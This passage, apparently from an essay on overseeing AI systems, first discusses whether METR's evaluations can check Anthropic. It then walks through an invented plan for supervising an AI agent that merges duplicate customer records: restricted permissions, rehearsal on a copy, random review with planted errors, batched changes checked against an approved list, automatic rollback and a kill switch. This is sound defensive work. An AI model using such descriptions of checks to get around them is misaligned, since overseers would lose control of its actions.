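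Gyges (2026) raised this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before METR's team started work. Gyges cited METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argued that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. That lack of independent authority is the main difference from driving tests, where a candidate who fails can't get a licence and an employer can't overrule DVSA. METR can publish a critical report, which may embarrass Anthropic or alert a regulator, but Anthropic chose to let METR in. Publication is still useful, because outsiders learned much less about how the companies test their models before these arrangements.

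### A supervision plan for one database

Suppose a company has 40,000 customer records, including about 1,200 pairs that seem to describe the same person, and wants an AI agent to merge each pair. Most pairs are easy to judge. The dangerous ones are those like a father and son with the same name and address, because merging their records would show one man's orders to the other. These figures are invented.

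An engineer sets up the agent, and a colleague from customer service, who knows the records and has no deadline for the project, reviews its work. The engineer first gives the agent a copy of the database to practise on. For the live database, the engineer creates an account that can edit customer records and mark them inactive, but can't delete them, send email, reach the backups or change its own permissions. The engineer then restores a backup to check it works. During a trial run, the engineer closes the agent's connection, cancels its access and checks that the database undoes the unfinished changes.

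Before seeing the agent's plan, the colleague writes down that there should be about 1,200 merges and no change in the total that customers owe. The agent then proposes to match people by name and address. The colleague thinks of the father and son, and adds date of birth. This correction prevents the agent from merging different people throughout the job. An automatic check of the totals would have missed those errors, because merging the wrong two people doesn't change what customers owe overall.

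The agent now carries out the merges on the copy. The colleague reviews 300 of them, picked at random, with 20 planted errors mixed in, and takes a break halfway. If the colleague catches all 20 planted errors and finds no real ones, there are probably no more than about 10 bad merges among the 1,200. If the colleague catches only 16 and still finds no real errors, that estimated maximum rises to about 13. If the colleague misses many more than four, someone else repeats the review.

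On the live database, the agent may make only the merges it listed during the rehearsal. It starts with 20, and the colleague looks at all of them. It then works in groups of about 100, each in its own transaction. Software compares every group with the list, and if anything differs, it undoes the group, stops the agent and alerts the engineer. The agent doesn't ask for approval of individual merges.

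The old records stay in the database, marked inactive, for 30 days. A log shows which record each order came from, so staff can separate two customers if one of them complains. At the end of the 30 days, the colleague reviews any complaints and approves the deletion, and the engineer carries it out from a different account.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Set up access, restore a backup and test the stop | 60 minutes |
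| Write down the expected result and review the plan | 30 minutes |
| Review 320 merges on the copy, at 30 seconds each | 160 minutes |
| Review the first 20 live merges | 10 minutes |
| Review complaints and approve the deletion | 10 minutes |
| Total | 4.5 hours |

Checking all 1,200 merges at the same speed would take 10 hours, and the colleague would probably read much less carefully by the end. For a shop's mailing list, the time saved justifies a few wrong merges that staff can undo. With medical records, one wrong merge could lead a doctor to prescribe a drug that the patient is allergic to, long before anyone complained. In that case, the company should spend the full 10 hours, spread over several days and more than one reviewer, before the agent touches the live database.
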